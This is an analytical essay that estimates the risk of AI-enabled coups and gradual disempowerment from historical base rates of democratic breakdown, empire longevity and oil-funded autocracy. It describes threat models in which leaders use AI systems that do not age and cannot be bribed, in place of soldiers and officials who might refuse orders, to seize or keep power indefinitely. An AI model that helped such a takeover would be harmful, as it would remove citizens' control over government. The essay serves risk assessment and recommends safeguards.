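By one count, democracies broke down 28 times between 2000 and 2019. There were roughly 116 democracies at any time, so about 1.2 per cent broke down each year, which gives an average democracy a one-in-five chance of breakdown over twenty years. For a rich country, the chance over the same period is about 3 per cent. The rich-country figure is the best available starting point for estimating the risk of a coup in a country such as the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

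Small risks in individual countries can add up. If thirty rich democracies each had an independent 3 per cent chance of breaking down within twenty years, the chance that at least one would do so would be 60 per cent. In most of these countries, a breakdown would be a national tragedy with limited effects elsewhere. It would matter much more in the country with the most advanced AI, where Forethought warns that the leaders of a coup might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

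The figures also support the idea that sitting leaders are now a greater danger to democracy than generals are. After 2000, the yearly risk of a military coup was 0.9 percentage points lower than in earlier decades, while the risk of an executive takeover was 0.6 points higher. At least 18 of the 28 breakdowns were executive takeovers. Between 2000 and September 2022, no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 fell to a military coup, although Thailand was close to that income level when it had a coup in 2014. Elected leaders ended democracy in two countries above that level, Turkey and the Maldives.

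Democratic breakdowns are correlated across countries. In the two decades after Mussolini took power in 1922, nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies fell to dictators or occupying armies. A century-long average hides such waves. If AI gave would-be autocrats the same new advantage in many countries at once, the risk of breakdown would rise in all of them, and the low rate of breakdowns in recent decades would be a poor guide to that risk.

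Researchers disagree even about how often a weakening democracy breaks down. Brownlee and Miao found that 30 countries experienced democratic backsliding between 2000 and 2019, and that democracy broke down in only eight of them (27 per cent). In a 2021 study by Boese and others, cited by von Knebel, only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once such a decline had begun, a breakdown rate of 80 per cent. The estimates probably differ because the studies covered different periods and required different amounts of decline. A stricter definition of backsliding leaves out many of the mild cases that recover, so the rate of breakdown among the rest is higher.

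The data end in 2019, so they miss a recent case in South Korea, a rich democracy. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but legislators got inside and voted to overturn the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively. The usual count would record this as one more democracy that survived, but it survived partly because the president had to rely on people, and AI might remove that protection.

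None of these rates is much help with gradual disempowerment. A country would probably still count as a democracy in most datasets if people voted in fair elections but their votes hardly influenced what AI-run agencies did.

### How long control might last

Some of the scenarios are alarming mainly because the new rulers might never lose power. Forethought argues that coup leaders could stay in control indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve their rule. There is no historical example of permanent control. Arbesman found that empires lasted about 220 years on average and faced a constant risk of ending, which implies that only about 1 per cent would last a thousand years. Scheffer found that young states grew more fragile with age, which makes very long survival look a little less likely.

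The chance of lasting control is the chance of gaining power multiplied by the chance of keeping it. If a coup has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding and the resulting regime has a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a millennium, the combined chance is 0.03 per cent. But many past regimes ended because a ruler died without a capable heir, a general rebelled or officials stopped obeying. AI systems that did not age and could not be bribed would remove some of these causes, so historical survival rates apply only to the extent that the usual causes of collapse remain.

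The same sort of reasoning can count against democracy. Mass elections are a recent development, and some writers whom von Knebel quotes have called democracy a historical accident. If we knew only that a trend had lasted 200 years, and assumed that we were equally likely to be at any point in its life, the chance that it would last another *t* years would be:

200 ÷ (200 + t)

That gives a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 20 years, 50 per cent for another 200 years and 17 per cent for another thousand. The 9 per cent chance of a reversal in the next 20 years is three times the risk of breakdown that Brownlee and Miao estimate for a single rich democracy. The two figures describe different events, since one country's democracy can fail without a worldwide reversal.

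By design, the formula leaves out everything else we know, including why democracy spread. Its result also depends on how we define the trend. Elections in which nearly all adults can vote are new, but councils and assemblies that limited rulers are very old. Counting from those makes shared power look much more durable, though it also adds many cases in which kings later replaced the councils.

### AI profits and oil money

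The strongest historical support for gradual disempowerment comes from research on how governments fund themselves. External financing was one of the strongest predictors of autocracy in the forty cases that Feinman's team scored, and oil producers became more democratic after their output peaked. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea when they compare a future state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", a country that relies on income such as oil money and so needs its citizens' taxes less.

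A hypothetical economy shows how AI could change who funds the government. The economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and company owners 40. The workers' share is close to what Kulveit's team reports for the United States over more than a century. The government taxes all income at 25 per cent, so it collects 15 units from workers and 10 from owners. AI then reduces the workers' share to 20 units. Total revenue is still 25, but workers now contribute only 5. If they all refused to pay, the government would lose a fifth of its revenue, compared with three-fifths before.

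AI profits resemble income from a mine in that a data centre can earn a great deal with few employees, and a government can guard it with a small force. AI might concentrate power more than oil did, because oil-rich rulers still need people to staff the army and police, and AI might replace many of them.

The main difference between oil and AI is ownership. Most oil-exporting governments nationalised their industry, whereas the leading AI companies are private, so a government would have to tax them. A president who depended on taxes from three or four companies would have less reason to bargain with the public but a strong reason to bargain with those companies. Power would still be concentrated in a small group, but the president would share it with the companies' owners. If the government took over the companies, the situation would be much closer to that of nationalised oil.

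Owners who can move their wealth abroad have more leverage over taxes, and von Knebel cites research suggesting that this made elites less afraid of democracy. An oil field can't be moved. AI is in between, because a data centre stays where it is but a company can build the next one in another country.

AI companies also differ from oil exporters in who their customers are. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor, but AI companies sell much of their output at home, directly to households or to businesses that serve them. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so people who have money to spend keep some economic leverage even if they no longer work. Kulveit's team expects this leverage to shrink as AI systems direct more of the economy's spending.

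If a rise in AI income harmed democracy as much as a fall in oil income helped it, which nobody has shown, a democracy that scored 85 out of 100 would lose the same 9 to 13 points and fall to between 72 and 76. That would be a serious decline, but the country would not be a dictatorship. Oil money also seems to do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to overthrow established democracies, and AI income might have the same effect.

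Brownlee and Miao's estimate of 97 per cent survival for rich democracies applies to income from ordinary production, not from oil and similar resources. If AI made a country ten times richer but most of the new income resembled income from oil, the extra wealth might not make its democracy any safer.

### The objection that AI is different

Every rate calculated so far comes from a world in which rulers needed large numbers of people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex work. AI could compete with people across almost all mental work and, with robots, do physical work too. Hadshar illustrates how much large projects have depended on human labour with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. If a few people could run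 something on that scale with AI systems, no past coup or empire would be a close comparison.

This is the most serious objection to using base rates here. The decline of the mass army did not stop democracy from spreading, but governments still needed workers, taxpayers and a good many soldiers. That case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if governments came to depend less on all of these groups at once.

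A separate objection is that AI can spread much faster than cavalry, which took centuries. That delay gave neighbouring states time to breed horses, build walls and learn from one another's defeats. The owner of an AI system can copy it as fast as computers become available. This speed makes a sudden seizure of power more plausible, because a group with a decisive advantage might act before anyone else could respond. But rapid copying also helps others catch up, so a country or company is less likely to keep the lasting lead it would need to outgrow the rest, unless it can keep the technology secret.

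The past cases are also too few and too closely connected to give precise rates, since later military revolutions built on earlier ones and democracies fell in waves. Anyone who treats these cases as independent will be far too confident in whatever conclusion they draw.

AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that base rates are still useful because they help to identify what is actually new. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. People invented many technologies in the same period without causing a disaster on this scale, so being new should not by itself raise our estimate of a technology's risk by much. A technology would be more worrying if it shared features with the things that did cause disasters.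 Steinhardt thinks AI does, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and act in coordinated groups.

Most powerful technologies did not produce a political takeover, so AI being a powerful new technology is a weak argument for expecting one. A much stronger argument is that AI removes the need for soldiers who might refuse an order. The risk of refusal limited past rulers, and without it the historical rate might no longer hold.

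We can see how much such an argument has to prove by splitting the estimate in two. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that, within twenty years, AI systems will have replaced most of the soldiers and officials in a particular rich democracy. If they have not, the chance of a breakdown stays at the historical 3 per cent. If they have, suppose it rises to 20 per cent. The overall estimate is:

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%

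All of these inputs except the 3 per cent are invented. But the equation can also be used to work backwards from an overall estimate. Someone who puts the overall chance at 25 per cent, and accepts the other two figures, must believe that widespread replacement would raise the risk of a breakdown to 47 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 3 per cent, they would have to believe either that replacement won't happen or that it would make no difference to the risk.

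The disagreement is then about questions people can investigate, such as who can give orders to military AI systems and whether anyone else can stop them. Governments can also change the answers. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. If those rules held, a country could replace many of its soldiers with AI without giving its leader the unchecked control that makes the higher figure plausible.
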